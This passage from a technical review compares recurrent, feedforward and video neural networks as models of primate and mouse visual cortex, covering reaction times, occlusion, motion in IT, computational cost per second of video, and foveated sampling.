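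The choice of control can also make recurrence seem less useful than it is. Kubilius and colleagues describe an earlier automated search by Aran Nayebi and others over many kinds of recurrent unit and long-range connection. The best network did well on ImageNet with fewer layers than the feedforward controls. Nayebi's team found that simple loops were not enough to beat those controls and that the network needed gated units, which regulate how much of each signal gets through. Spoerer and colleagues found that simple loops could beat feedforward controls. They suggest that the earlier comparison was uneven because Nayebi's simple recurrent networks had only 39% to 45% as many parameters as the feedforward ones.

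Newer work doesn't always control for computation. In *Deep Feedback Models*, Calhas and Oliveira (2025) fed a network's late output back to its input over five steps. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 pixels across, it reached 41.8% accuracy, compared with 36.3% for a feedforward network that made one pass. The gain could come from the feedback or just from the additional computation. With the strongest noise they tested, the gain shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8, although feedback is supposed to help most with noisy pictures.

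### Networks with the same amount of computation

To separate the effect of recurrence from that of extra computation, Spoerer's team also trained the unrolled version of their recurrent network. It had the same connections and did the same number of operations, but it could learn different weights for each step. This gave it 212.7 million parameters instead of 28.9 million, about the same sevenfold ratio as in the worked example. The unrolled network recognised pictures more accurately, so with equal computation, extra layers worked better than recurrence.

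A recurrent network can recover some of this loss by stopping early. At each step it produces a probability pᵢ for every category i. Spoerer and colleagues measured its uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one category has all the probability and highest when every category is equally likely. The network stops as soon as entropy falls below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives faster answers and more errors. If 80% of pictures need one step and the other 20% need all eight, the average is 2.4 steps.

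The researchers adjusted the threshold until the recurrent network used, on average, as many FLOPs as each feedforward network in turn, leaving out the one with wider filters, which had done worse than the smaller baseline. The recurrent network was then about as accurate as each of the others. The largest difference was 0.7 points, in favour of the baseline network. When they instead ran the recurrent network for a fixed number of steps, it was somewhat less accurate than the deeper network for the same number of FLOPs. The computation saved on easy pictures thus roughly made up for using the same weights at every step.

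If recurrent and feedforward networks of equal accuracy need about the same average number of operations, an estimate of the brain's computation based on a feedforward classifier isn't too low merely because the classifier has no loops. The evidence is limited to fairly small networks, the best of which still misclassified more than a third of ImageNet pictures. The result may also depend on training the recurrent network to answer well at every step, including the first.

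A feedforward network can vary how much computation it uses if it has outputs at intermediate layers. Spoerer's unrolled network has an output after each time step's worth of layers, so it could stop at any of them. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte count this flexibility among the main benefits of recurrence, since a feedforward network's depth is fixed, but recurrence isn't required for it.

### Predicting how long people take

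If a recurrent network needs more steps for some pictures than for others, the number of steps it needs for each picture might predict people's reaction times. To test this, Spoerer's team asked 20 people to decide as quickly as possible whether each of 96 pictures showed something animate (such as a face or an animal's body) or inanimate.

Each network had eight outputs, spaced from early to late in its processing and all trained to make the same decision. A network's reaction time was the position of the first output whose entropy fell below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold using one set of people and pictures and tested it on others. The same measure could be applied to feedforward networks, because some pictures might become clear at an early layer and others only at a late one.

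The recurrent network trained on ecoset predicted people's reaction times better than every feedforward network, including its own unrolled version. The comparison with the unrolled version is the most informative, because it does the same number of operations over the same number of stages but uses different weights at each stage. Reusing the same weights therefore seems to make a network's timing more like a person's.

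Training also mattered. The recurrent network trained on ImageNet did not significantly outperform Xception, a well-known feedforward classifier, or the deeper feedforward network trained on ecoset. No feedforward network predicted reaction times significantly better than a recurrent network whose weights were random except for those of its outputs. Some of the recurrent networks' success may therefore have little to do with what they learned about objects. Other people's reaction times predicted a person's reaction times better than any of the networks did.

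Reaction times could also vary without loops in visual cortex. A feedforward network might repeatedly produce a noisy answer while a separate decision stage adds up the answers until the combined evidence is strong enough. Pictures near the boundary between animate and inanimate would then take longer. Spoerer and colleagues find this less natural than a single network that does both, but their experiment doesn't rule it out.

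### Explaining away an obstacle

Recurrence might help most with partly hidden objects, and explaining-away gives a specific reason. In probability theory, when two causes could each produce the same observation, evidence for one makes the other less necessary. Suppose a viewer sees an object that is either a boot or a pullover, and no heel is visible. The heel of an unobstructed boot would be out of sight perhaps 5% of the time, and a pullover never has one, so the missing heel favours the pullover by 20 to 1. If the viewer then notices a bag covering the spot where a heel would be, no heel would be visible in either case. The ratio falls to 1 to 1, and the missing heel no longer counts against the boot.

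A network with loops could do this by recognising the bag first and sending that information back to where it processes the hidden object. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (2026) tested this with 23 network designs. Each picture showed two items, drawn from T-shirts, pullovers, bags and ankle boots, with one covering 50% to 75% of the other. The researchers trained one version of each design to name only the item behind and another to name both. When trained to name both, most of the recurrent networks named the front item one step before the one behind.

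Almost all of these recurrent networks became better at naming the hidden item when they also had to name the one in front of it. Feedforward networks, which named both at once, became slightly worse. The front item, which is fully visible, showed no such benefit. Recurrent networks that had to name the hidden item first did worse on it than those that named it second.

The researchers then interfered with the loop directly by replacing a network's internal activity after the first step with activity from the same network when it was shown a different picture. In that picture, the hidden item was the same but a different item covered it. The network then made more mistakes about the hidden item, but hardly any more about the covering item. The effect was greatest when they replaced activity in the early layers. So the network was using information about the covering item at the level of fairly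 simple features.

However, feedforward networks can also do this. The researchers built some that named the front item at an intermediate layer and the hidden item at a later one. These named the hidden item more accurately than networks with the opposite order, even though both processed it through the same number of layers. The advantage comes from identifying the front item before the hidden one, and either loops or extra layers make that order easy to arrange.

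Overall accuracy followed the same pattern. It was only weakly related to a network's number of parameters but strongly related to its computational depth. This depth is the number of successive transformations between input and output, whether they come from layers or from repeated steps. The benefit levelled off beyond a depth of about eight. A feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent one. Forcing some of its layers to share weights made it slightly worse, so repeating the same computation had no advantage in itself.

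The researchers also looked for explaining-away in people. Viewers saw a single object, then a picture of two overlapping objects, and had to name the one behind. When the first object was the same as the one in front, they were right 76.5% of the time and answered in 0.935 seconds, compared with 72.5% and 0.974 seconds when it was a random other object. Ordinary priming, which makes an object easier to recognise after it has been seen once, should have made people more likely to name the front object by mistake.

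This shows that people use information about an obstacle. It doesn't show how that information travels through the brain, because the preview gave viewers time to process the obstacle before the test picture appeared. They may simply have learned from the preview which object to ignore. The experiment ran online, and only 41 of 182 participants passed the checks on attention and response times.

The recordings described earlier suggest that prefrontal cortex helps V4 respond to partly hidden shapes. A separate model shows what such feedback could accomplish. It is a recurrent network that receives a picture of a partly covered item and a picture of the item in front, and reconstructs the covered item over five steps. A classifier trained without covered items recognised these reconstructions almost as well as a classifier trained on covered items recognised the original pictures. However,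 reconstruction was much harder than naming, and the model did badly when the hidden item could appear at any angle.

### A broad test on people and networks

*Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* reports on networks trained on partly hidden objects. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, instead trained networks on ordinary pictures, then tested how well they handled many kinds of difficulty and whether they made the same mistakes as people.

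They tested 231 people online and analysed the results of 218, after excluding 13 for low accuracy. The pictures showed people, cats, birds, trees, fire hydrants, buildings, buses and bananas. Besides a plain version of each picture, there were 16 manipulations that earlier work had linked to recurrent processing:

- Two had backgrounds with light or heavy clutter.
- Four covered 40% or 80% of the object with black blobs, either many small ones or a few large ones.
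- Four deleted the same proportions of the object.
- Four showed the object through holes in a black surface.
- Two scrambled either the coarse or the fine structure of the picture.

Each picture appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a mask in half of the conditions, and the viewer chose one of the eight categories. The mask reduced accuracy on the harder manipulations but not significantly on the easier ones. People also tended to take longer to answer on the manipulations where the mask reduced accuracy more (a correlation of 0.92). By the usual criteria, then, the harder pictures engaged recurrent processing.

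The 15 networks came from three families. Six were feedforward, and nine were recurrent, with lateral connections, feedback connections or both. Two of the feedforward networks were deeper versions of small ones, built to have roughly as many parameters as the large recurrent networks in their families. The recurrent networks generally ran for five steps. After training on ImageNet, each network was trained further on 32,000 pictures of the eight categories. Maniquet and colleagues repeated this further training 20 times per network to separate real differences from chance.

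Larger networks were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69 between accuracy and number of parameters. The correlation rose to 0.75 on the hard manipulations, where recurrence should have helped most. Once the researchers controlled for size, recurrence made no significant difference. The best network, VGG16, is a large feedforward classifier with about 110 million parameters, and it was about 10% more accurate on average than the others.

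They then checked whether the same manipulations were difficult for networks and people. The correlation was above 0.65 for every network, and larger networks again came closer to people. VGG16 reached 0.85. In the other two families, the deeper feedforward networks matched people better than any recurrent network did. No type of loop was especially helpful for a particular manipulation. For example, lateral connections in the part of a network that corresponds to V1 gave no particular help with cluttered backgrounds, although experiments on animals suggest that loops in V1 help separate figures from backgrounds.

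The last comparison looked at the wrong answers people and networks gave, such as calling a cat a bird. Larger recurrent networks matched people's errors less well than smaller ones (the correlation between size and match was −0.84). Among feedforward networks, the match did not decline with size. With masks, recurrent networks' errors correlated with people's at 0.15, compared with 0.30 for feedforward networks. Without masks, the correlations were 0.30 for recurrent networks and 0.36 for feedforward networks.

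The finding about errors is less secure than the finding about accuracy. People got 89% of the pictures right, which leaves few mistakes to compare, and the two halves of the human data had a correlation of only 0.52. The evidence for the decline with size comes from nine networks. There is also a hint in favour of recurrence, because the recurrent networks came much closer to the feedforward ones when no mask interrupted people's late processing. That is roughly what one would expect if the loops in the networks did something similar to the loops in the brain, though Maniquet and colleagues found no clear advantage for recurrent networks with or without masks.

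Their result for size may reflect depth, because they measured size by parameters and their feedforward control networks gained parameters by gaining layers. In the experiments on overlapping clothes, which varied the two more independently, depth mattered much more than the number of parameters. The training also differed. Maniquet's networks were never trained on covered or scrambled objects, so training did not specifically push their loops to handle such images. The researchers suggest training on tasks that need recurrence. They also looked at only one time step of each recurrent network and didn't examine how its answers developed.

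Even with these reservations, the experiment undermines the common assumption that adding the kinds of loops researchers normally use is enough to make a network see more like a person. The loops did not have this effect even on pictures for which people appear to use loops.

### Saving neurons or computing something new

Most of these results fit the view that recurrence lets a brain of limited size reuse its neurons. Recurrent networks outperform feedforward networks with the same number of weights, perform about as well as those with the same average computation, and do worse than those with no limit on the number of weights.

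A recurrent network uses the same neurons and connections for several steps of processing, which is a large benefit for an animal. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte stress that the equivalent feedforward network may be too big to fit in a head. Neurons and their connections take up space and use energy even when idle, and an animal has to set the strength of each connection from limited experience or a limited genome. Because visual cortex reuses its neurons, we can't work out from its size how many steps of processing a picture gets.

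This saving is possible only when the same operation is useful more than once, as in tracing a contour. There are far too many possible curves for a network to store a template for each, but they all follow the rule that neighbouring edges point in nearly the same direction. A layer can apply this rule repeatedly through lateral connections. If each step links only the next edge, a curve of 20 edges needs 19 steps, or 19 feedforward layers with copies of the same rule. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite a network of this type, by Drew Linsley and others, that competed with the best feedforward networks on a contour task while using far fewer parameters.

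The distinction between recurrent and feedforward networks is also less sharp than it looks from their wiring diagrams. Many feedforward classifiers keep only the strongest response in a small group of units, or divide each response by the total activity around it. A program does this in one operation, but neurons would have to inhibit one another through lateral connections. Feedforward classifiers may therefore already do some of what loops do in the brain.

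The evidence that loops compute something deep feedforward networks miss is mainly about timing. Recurrent networks track human brain activity over time better than feedforward networks with the same number of parameters, and one predicted reaction times better than its unrolled version. Even the deeper feedforward networks that Kar's team tested left most of IT's late response unexplained. These are real shortcomings in feedforward networks as models of the brain's mechanism, but none of these experiments found a recognition task that a system with loops could do and a deep enough feedforward network, with suitable training, could not.

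Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte nevertheless favour the stronger claim, and their best argument for it concerns input that keeps changing. They compare visual cortex to a Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving things. At every moment the filter predicts what it should observe next and then corrects itself:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (observation − predicted observation)

The prediction comes from the previous estimate, and the gain sets how much weight the new observation gets. Each estimate therefore depends on everything the filter has observed so far. Unrolling the filter would take another set of layers for each time step, so a feedforward network of fixed depth can only approximate it from a limited stretch of the recent past.

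This ability is no use to a network that learns from unrelated still pictures. Remembering a banana doesn't help it recognise the bus that comes next, and van Bergen and Kriegeskorte expect that such a network would learn to rely on little more than its feedforward weights. ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and the image set that Maniquet and colleagues used all consist of unrelated still pictures, so comparing accuracy on them can't reveal this advantage.

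## Responses to moving images and the test of video models

Outside the laboratory, the eye almost always receives a continuous scene in which things move, pass behind one another and come back into view, rather than a series of unrelated still pictures. Some of what people see in such a scene isn't in any single frame, so a single-image classifier can't detect it however many layers it has.

### What a sequence adds to its frames

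Two photographs of a ball in mid-air, taken in quick succession, show whether it is rising or falling, but a single photograph doesn't. Motion can also make an object visible. Bai, O'Connell and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways*, made 2,520 videos of abstract solid shapes that turned through 50 degrees in 400 milliseconds. High-contrast textures covered both the shape and its background, so the shape disappeared when it stopped moving. People matched shapes across different textures almost perfectly.

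In *IT Duration Coding Reflects Stimulus History*, Chuaqui, Dunnhofer and Kar (2026) tested whether activity in IT reflects how long an object has been present. They recorded from 119 IT neurons while macaques watched videos, some in their natural order and some with the same frames scrambled, and used the activity to estimate the object's duration. The estimates correlated with the true durations at 0.68 for videos in natural order and 0.60 for scrambled ones. Since the frames were identical, the response to a frame must depend partly on the frames before it. Still-image networks showed no such difference. Video networks showed a difference about as large as IT's, though their estimates were less accurate overall.

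Finally, earlier frames make it possible to predict later ones. A typical IT neuron responds about 90 milliseconds after light reaches the eye, and a ball thrown at 10 metres per second travels 90 centimetres in that time. Prediction could compensate for this delay. *Predictive neural representations of naturalistic dynamic input* (de Vries and Wurm, 2023) reports human brain activity that matched upcoming motion. The activity preceded the motion by about 110 milliseconds for simple motion at each point of the image, 200 for body movements as seen from the viewer's angle, and 500 for body movements described independently of viewpoint.

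The simplest way to process a video is to run a still-image network on every frame. The network's response to a frame doesn't depend on the frames before it, so shuffling the frames only reorders the responses and leaves their average over the clip unchanged. Any comparison between frames has to happen in a later stage.

A video network compares frames internally. One method is to extend its filters in time:

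output(x, y, t) = φ( Σ w(i, j, k) × input(x + i, y + j, t − k) + b )

The sum runs over neighbouring positions i and j, as in an ordinary filter, and also over the current frame (k = 0) and a few earlier ones. Suppose a filter has two weights, both equal to 1, one for a point in the current frame and one for the point's left-hand neighbour in the previous frame. The constant b is −1.5, and φ replaces negative totals with zero. When a single bright spot of value 1 moves one pixel to the right per frame and reaches the point, both weights apply to it at once, and the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the spot stands still or moves left, at most one weight applies to it at a time, so the output stays at zero. The filter therefore detects rightward motion in a single forward pass, without loops. It uses only one earlier frame, whereas a recurrent network can carry information forward indefinitely.

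### Motion in an area known for objects

The ventral stream of visual cortex seems to process how objects move as well as what they are. Neuroscientists have traditionally assigned location and motion to the dorsal stream, along the top of the brain, which would let a test of object recognition leave motion out. *Object motion representation in the macaque ventral stream* (Ramezanpour, Ilic and colleagues, 2024) questioned this division. It uses recordings from V4 and IT, two ventral areas, to study how they represent an object's speed and direction, and relates this activity to two tasks. One was to compare speeds, which requires only information in the video, and the other was to predict what would happen next. Stimulating IT with small electrical currents confirmed that it plays a causal role in both tasks. Decoding alone cannot show this, although stimulation can also affect other areas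 connected to IT.

Raman, Bognár and colleagues (2023), working in a different laboratory, also found a mixture of motion and shape in responses to moving monkey bodies (*Bodies in motion*). Neurons' preferences depended on both movement and static features in IT, but mainly on movement in the upper bank of the superior temporal sulcus, a fold beside IT.

However, Kong, Jagadeesh and Livingstone (2025), in *Investigating temporal integration in primate visual cortex using naturalistic video stimuli*, found little sign that IT combines information over long periods. They collected 30 hours of recordings while macaques watched 960 three-second videos, played normally, in reverse or as a single still frame. A decoder could identify the action in a video, but it was no more accurate with the original videos than with the still frames. IT activity at one moment predicted activity only at nearby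 moments.

The decoding result may still be compatible with a role for motion. Kong and colleagues averaged each response over time, which discards the temporal order that made a large difference to the recurrent decoder of Anthes and colleagues. Many actions are also recognisable from one frame, since a person in a pool is probably swimming. The narrow band is harder to explain away. IT's memory may well be long enough to register motion and the order of nearby frames but too short to follow a three-second event.

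### Video models against recordings from IT

If IT only repeats a still-image computation on each frame, a still-image network should predict its activity throughout a video. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar, 2026) tested this with recordings from 131 IT sites in two macaques. The monkeys kept their eyes on one spot while watching 300-millisecond clips of 18 frames each. The researchers compared the responses with feedforward networks for still images, recurrent networks, and networks trained on video.

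Feedforward networks predicted a good part of the early response, from about 90 to 180 milliseconds after the clip began, but did much worse on the late response, from about 480 to 570. Recurrent networks did no better than feedforward ones. Video networks did modestly but reliably better on the late response. For a subset of neurons, the better predictor changed from still-image networks in the early window to video networks in the late one.

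*Dynamic Object Processing in Macaque IT Cortex* (2025), an earlier conference abstract by the same team, gave figures for the decline. Networks that process one frame at a time explained about 51% of the variance in the early response but only about 19% in the late one. The late activity wasn't just noise, since it was fairly consistent between repeated showings and a decoder could identify the object from it 58% of the time at about 500 milliseconds, compared with 10% by chance.

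The timing of the late window makes the low figure harder to interpret. The last of 18 frames in a 300-millisecond clip appears at about 283 milliseconds, so its first signals reach a typical IT neuron at about 375 milliseconds. (The abstract gives the clips' length as 500 milliseconds, but 18 frames at its stated rate of 60 per second last 300.) By 480 milliseconds, the clip has been over for 180 milliseconds. The late response may therefore include a reaction to the clip's disappearance, which a network that processes only the clip's frames would not be expected to reproduce. This timing problem doesn't affect the comparison between video and still-image networks, since all of them were tested against the same late responses.

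Dunnhofer and colleagues then tested what the video networks had captured by training a decoder to read an object's direction of motion from late activity, either in 83 IT neurons or in a network. The decoder had its own memory, so it could compare frames even when the network hadn't. On ordinary videos, the decoder was more accurate with video networks than with the other networks.

The researchers next tested the same decoders on "appearance-free" versions of the videos, in which random pixels replaced the picture and moved just as the original object had. A single frame looks like noise, and only the changes between frames reveal the object's path. The decoder for IT still read the direction well. The decoders for all three kinds of network failed, and accuracy fell to chance even for the video networks.

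This is a strict test because the decoder learned only from ordinary videos. A network that fails may still carry information about the motion of random pixels, but in a different format that a new decoder could learn to read. Failure shows only that the network didn't represent the same motion in the same way when the object looked different. IT represented the motion consistently, as a downstream neuron with fixed connections would need.

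The failure doesn't show that the task requires loops either. In a talk abstract published in the Vision Sciences Society's *Motion* (2024), Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge compared two ways to separate a moving object from a moving background. RAFT, a deep network, estimates motion by matching features between successive frames. Spatio-temporal energy filters, like the two-weight filter above, respond directly to patterns of motion, and many researchers believe they are the main mechanism for motion in human vision. The two methods did almost equally well on ordinary videos. When random dots replaced the textures, RAFT's output contained hardly any information about the object, while the energy filters were only mildly affected. A fairly simple feedforward mechanism can therefore do the task without appearance cues, and the networks that fail probably lack suitable filters or training.

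Newer results in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) support this. The study compared people and macaque IT with a wider range of networks, including networks that separate objects from backgrounds, networks that estimate motion, and predictive world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop. Most networks trained to recognise the content of videos still did poorly when the appearance changed and the motion stayed the same. Predictive world models did well, and matched IT more closely than any other video networks. Video networks as a class are therefore no longer limited to chance performance when they cannot use appearance.

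Bai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their camouflaged shapes. Of the 1,280 networks they evaluated, video networks that had learned to predict missing parts of natural videos best matched both monkey neurons and human behaviour. What a network has learned to do with several frames seems to matter more than whether it can take them in.

The networks still differ from IT in two ways. First, IT's response to a video depends mainly on appearance at first and later represents motion independently of appearance, and none of the networks in Kar's comparison reproduced this change. The second difference involves an aftereffect in which a still object can appear slightly displaced after a person watches motion in one direction for a while. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*,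 found that such an aftereffect shifts the position represented in IT but not in the feedforward, recurrent or video networks they tested. A better estimate of position wouldn't remove this difference in mechanism, because the brain is making an error that the networks don't make.

### Scans of people watching videos

Functional MRI is much slower than electrode recording, but it can cover the whole of human visual cortex, whereas electrodes sample a few hundred neurons. *One hundred neural networks and brains watching videos* (Sartzetaki, Roig and colleagues, 2025) used functional MRI to compare about a hundred networks with human brains. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex than Observed Video* (Bang, Chung and Kim, 2026) reports that the earlier study found combining frames improved the match mainly in early visual areas, while training on classification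 mattered more in later areas. This makes sense if early areas detect local movement and later ones represent what is moving.

Comparing existing video and image networks can't isolate the effect of combining frames, because the two usually also differ in training data. For still images, Conwell and colleagues found in 2024 that a network's training images affected its match to the brain more than its architecture or task did. Scoring well in one brain region is also a weak test of a model. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the pattern of a network's scores across regions with the pattern obtained when one brain is compared with another.

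Motion probably matters much less in some regions than in others. In *NEvo*, Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) used a network fitted to brain scans to search for two-second videos that would strongly activate a chosen region. They then replaced each video with its first frame, held still. The predicted response in MT, a motion area, was 0.61 units higher for the video than for the frame. In a region that responds to faces, the difference was 0.14. These are model predictions, not new scans, but they would help explain why still-image networks have modelled the ventral stream so well.

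Bang and colleagues tested the idea that visual cortex predicts what comes next. They used scans of ten people who had watched 1,102 three-second videos, and gave the same videos to a diffusion model that generates the following second by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. During this process, the model has separate activity for the observed video and for the future frames it is generating. The activity for future frames explained 33% of the explainable variance in visual cortex, compared with 21% for the observed video.

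The researchers also compared the generator with its parent, the network that other developers had trained further to make it. The parent reconstructed the observed video from a noisy version instead of continuing it. The table shows the percentage of explainable variance that each network predicted.

| Region | Generating the next second | Reconstructing the observed video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V1 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
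| V2, V3 and V4 | 31.7 | 31.0 |
| Dorsal stream | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Later ventral stream | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| MT and its neighbours | 43.6 | 36.3 |

The advantage of generating the future is absent in V1 and largest in later areas, as one would expect if those areas predict further ahead. But the network computes its future frames from the observed video, so its activity while generating them may just be a better summary of that video. The match was best at the first step of generation, when the future frames were still almost pure noise and didn't yet show any particular future. Bang and colleagues suggest that the brain may likewise represent a range of possible futures. A summary of the past would produce the same result, and the scans can't separate the two explanations because they provide only one response per video.

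A network didn't need to generate future frames to match visual cortex well. The researchers also tested 80 other networks, and video networks that had learned without labels matched best overall, better than the generator. Their lead shrank towards the later areas.

The generator also needed only a small fraction of its computation to produce its most brain-like response. It has 40 layers and runs for 50 steps, and the best match came from the twelfth layer at the first step, after 12 of 2,000 passes through a layer (0.6%). The remaining passes turn a rough prediction of the future into detailed frames, which visual cortex may not do. The generator's total computation would therefore be a poor guide to how much computation vision requires.

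### A mouse model with a memory and moving eyes

A network can also learn directly from neural recordings, in which case its designers can give it the same input as the animal. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built such a model of mouse visual cortex. It receives continuous video at about 30 frames per second and predicts the activity of individual neurons. It has four parts:

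1. The perspective module uses a camera's view of the pupil to work out how the eye has turned. It then traces rays from each point on the retina to the screen, so the model receives the image that falls on the eye and not the image on the monitor.
2. The modulation module tracks running speed and pupil size, which reflect how alert the mouse is.
3. The core applies filters that extend over several frames, followed by recurrent layers.
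4. The readout combines the core's features at one location, the neuron's receptive field, to predict that neuron's activity.

The recurrent layers use long short-term memory, in which learned gates control what the network retains. At each position in a map, the stored value C changes from frame to frame as follows:

C(t) = F(t) × C(t−1) + I(t) × G(t)

G is the new content. The gates F and I, both between 0 and 1, set how much of the old value to keep and how much of G to add. The network calculates all three from its current input and its previous output. If F stays at 0.9 and nothing new is added, slightly less than half of the stored value remains after seven frames, or about a quarter of a second.

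The researchers trained a shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the rest of the model to new mice. On natural videos, these models needed less than 30 minutes of data per mouse to reach a normalised correlation of 0.65 with the recorded responses, where 1 is the best score that noise in the recordings allows. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. The models with the shared core also predicted responses to still photographs, moving dots and noise patterns better, although they had learned only from natural videos.

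The new design was 25% to 46% more accurate than the previous best model when both were trained on the same data. Removing any one component made little difference. Accuracy fell by 2.3% without the eye-position module, by 2.8% without the module for running and pupil size, and by 0.88% when ordinary filters replaced those that span several frames. Wang and colleagues attribute most of their model's performance to the larger amount of training data.

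Time and eye position may matter more to vision than these small effects indicate. When the filters covered only one frame, the model could still detect motion by combining frames in its recurrent layers. The researchers didn't report a test without those layers, which would have measured how much the loops contributed. The mice's heads were also fixed, which limited how much their view could change.

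The microscope also measured each neuron's activity only six or seven times a second, and the researchers interpolated these values to match the video. A 30-millisecond delay, like the one Kar's team found for challenge images in monkeys, would be almost invisible at that rate. The model is strong evidence that a network with loops and a corrected view can predict activity in mouse cortex over continuous video, but it only weakly indicates what each feature contributes.

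### What a second of video costs

A video network doesn't necessarily use more computation than a still-image network run on every frame. The comparison depends on how many frames the video network processes at once and how often it has to produce an output.

Consider a vision transformer about the size of ViT-L/16, with 300 million weights, 24 layers and 1,024 numbers to describe each patch. A picture 224 pixels wide contains 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. For N patches, one pass costs roughly

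2 × 300 million × N + 4 × 24 × 1,024 × N².

The first term is the computation for applying the weights to every patch, and the second is for comparing every patch with every other. Processing one picture takes about 121 billion FLOPs, nearly all from the first term. At 30 frames per second, that is 3.6 trillion FLOPs per second.

A common design for video uses blocks that are 16 pixels wide and two frames long instead of flat patches. A 16-frame clip then has 8 × 196 = 1,568 blocks and takes 1.18 trillion FLOPs to process. The next table applies the formula to several ways of processing footage at 30 frames per second. The figures are calculated for one size of network, not measured.

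| Method | Trillion FLOPs per second of footage |
| --- | --- |
| Still-image network on every frame | 3.6 |
| Video network on successive 16-frame clips | 2.2 |
| The same, using every second frame | 1.1 |
| Video network on successive 64-frame clips | 3.6 |
| Video network on the latest 16 frames, run again for each new frame | 35 |

With short clips, the video network needs less computation because each block covers two frames. With longer clips, comparing every block with every other cancels out this reduction. The method in the last row is the closest to what an animal needs, because an animal can't wait half a second for a clip to finish before it reacts. But this method processes every frame 16 times.

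A network with a memory avoids the repetition because it processes each new frame once and combines it with what it has stored. If its lateral filters are as large as its feedforward filters, each layer needs about twice as many operations per frame as a layer without lateral filters, however far back its memory reaches. For continuous input, recurrence can therefore reduce the number of operations as well as the number of neurons. A transformer can similarly reduce operations if its processing of each frame draws only on that frame and earlier ones, because it can store and reuse its results for the earlier frames.

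The choice of still-image network affects the compute estimate more than most of the rows in the table do. At Carlsmith's figure of about 10 billion FLOPs per image, ResNet-152 would use 0.3 trillion FLOPs per second at the same frame rate, a twelfth of what the transformer would use.

All these methods do the same work whether or not anything in the scene has changed. Video compression takes advantage of the fact that successive frames are usually much alike. It stores an occasional full frame and, for the others, mostly the differences. A network could do something similar, because filtering is additive:

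B ∗ x(t) = B ∗ x(t−1) + B ∗ (x(t) − x(t−1))

Here x(t) is the current frame, and the last term is zero wherever nothing has changed. The network can keep its previous result there and calculate new values only elsewhere. Suppose a square 40 pixels wide moves 4 pixels sideways across a still background. At most 44 × 40 = 1,760 of the picture's 50,176 pixels change, or 3.5%. A filter 3 pixels wide spreads the change by one pixel in every direction, so the first layer must update 46 × 42 = 1,932 positions, or 3.9%, and the second layer 4.2%.

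The saving shrinks in later layers, where each unit draws on a large part of the picture, so a small change can affect nearly every unit. The saving also depends on a steady view, because when the eye or camera turns, almost every pixel changes even if the scene stays the same. Compression programs handle this by recording how far parts of the image have shifted, and a network would have to shift its stored maps in a similar way.

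Transformers can save computation by leaving out blocks of video that add little. If a 64-frame clip loses half its blocks, the first term of the cost falls by half and the second by three-quarters, so the total drops to about 37% of the original. It is largely unknown whether the remaining computation would still resemble the brain's. *Brain-Aligned Multi-Stream Video Transformers with Sparse Self-Selection* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check how such shortcuts affect a network's match to brain activity.

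## Foveated vision and eye movements

A video network normally receives frames that are equally sharp everywhere, from a camera that holds fairly still. The human eye covers a field about 180 degrees wide but picks up fine detail only at the centre of gaze, so it has to keep moving to inspect a scene. This greatly reduces the input, but the amount of computation saved depends on how often the eye has to look and how much computation it takes to combine the resulting views.

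### How sharpness falls away from the centre of gaze

The fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina, is packed with cones, the cells people use for colour and fine detail. Cones become sparser with distance from the fovea, and so do the ganglion cells that carry the retina's signals to the brain. V1 has the same bias. A degree of the visual field takes up far more of V1 at the centre than near the edge, which researchers call cortical magnification. Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026), in *FOVI*, use a standard formula for it:

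M(r) = 1/(r + a)

Here r is the distance from the centre of gaze in degrees, and M is proportional to the length of cortex that each degree gets. The constant a sets how quickly M falls, since M is half its central value at r = a. Adding up M from the centre outwards gives the distance across the cortex:

w(r) = ∫₀ʳ 1/(s + a) ds = ln((r + a)/a)

With a = 1 degree, the first 9 degrees take up 2.3 units of cortex, and the remaining 81 degrees out to the edge take up only 2.2.

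The same formula gives an idealised estimate of the saving. Cortex is a sheet that stretches in both directions, so the number of samples per square degree is proportional to M². If the visual field is a flat disc of radius R, the total is

N = ∫₀ᴿ 2πr/(r + a)² dr = 2π [ln((R + a)/a) + a/(R + a) − 1]

For a = 1 and R = 90 degrees, N is about 22.1. Sampling the whole disc at the central density would take πR²/a², or about 25,400 samples, which is about 1,150 times as many. Half of the foveated samples fall within 14 degrees of the centre, in about 2% of the field's area.

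The factor of 1,150 depends heavily on the value chosen for a. It rises to about 3,850 if a is half a degree and falls to about 355 if a is 2 degrees. It also depends on the width of the field, and is only 13 over the central 10 degrees, the part used in tests of core object recognition. Foveation therefore matters much less for core object recognition, which researchers usually compare with image classification, than for seeing a whole scene.

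Blauch and colleagues calculated from measurements of cortex that if V1 gave every part of the visual field as much space as it gives the centre, its long axis would grow about 25-fold, to 1.2 metres. At its present size, V1 could cover a field only 3 degrees wide at full sharpness.

### Three eye movements a second

People make around 200,000 eye movements a day, or about 3.5 a second over 16 waking hours, according to Sulewski, Amme and colleagues (2026) in *Fixation duration on natural scenes is explained by memory encoding*. These rapid jumps are called saccades, and the pauses between them are called fixations. Fixations can last anywhere from less than 150 milliseconds to more than 500.

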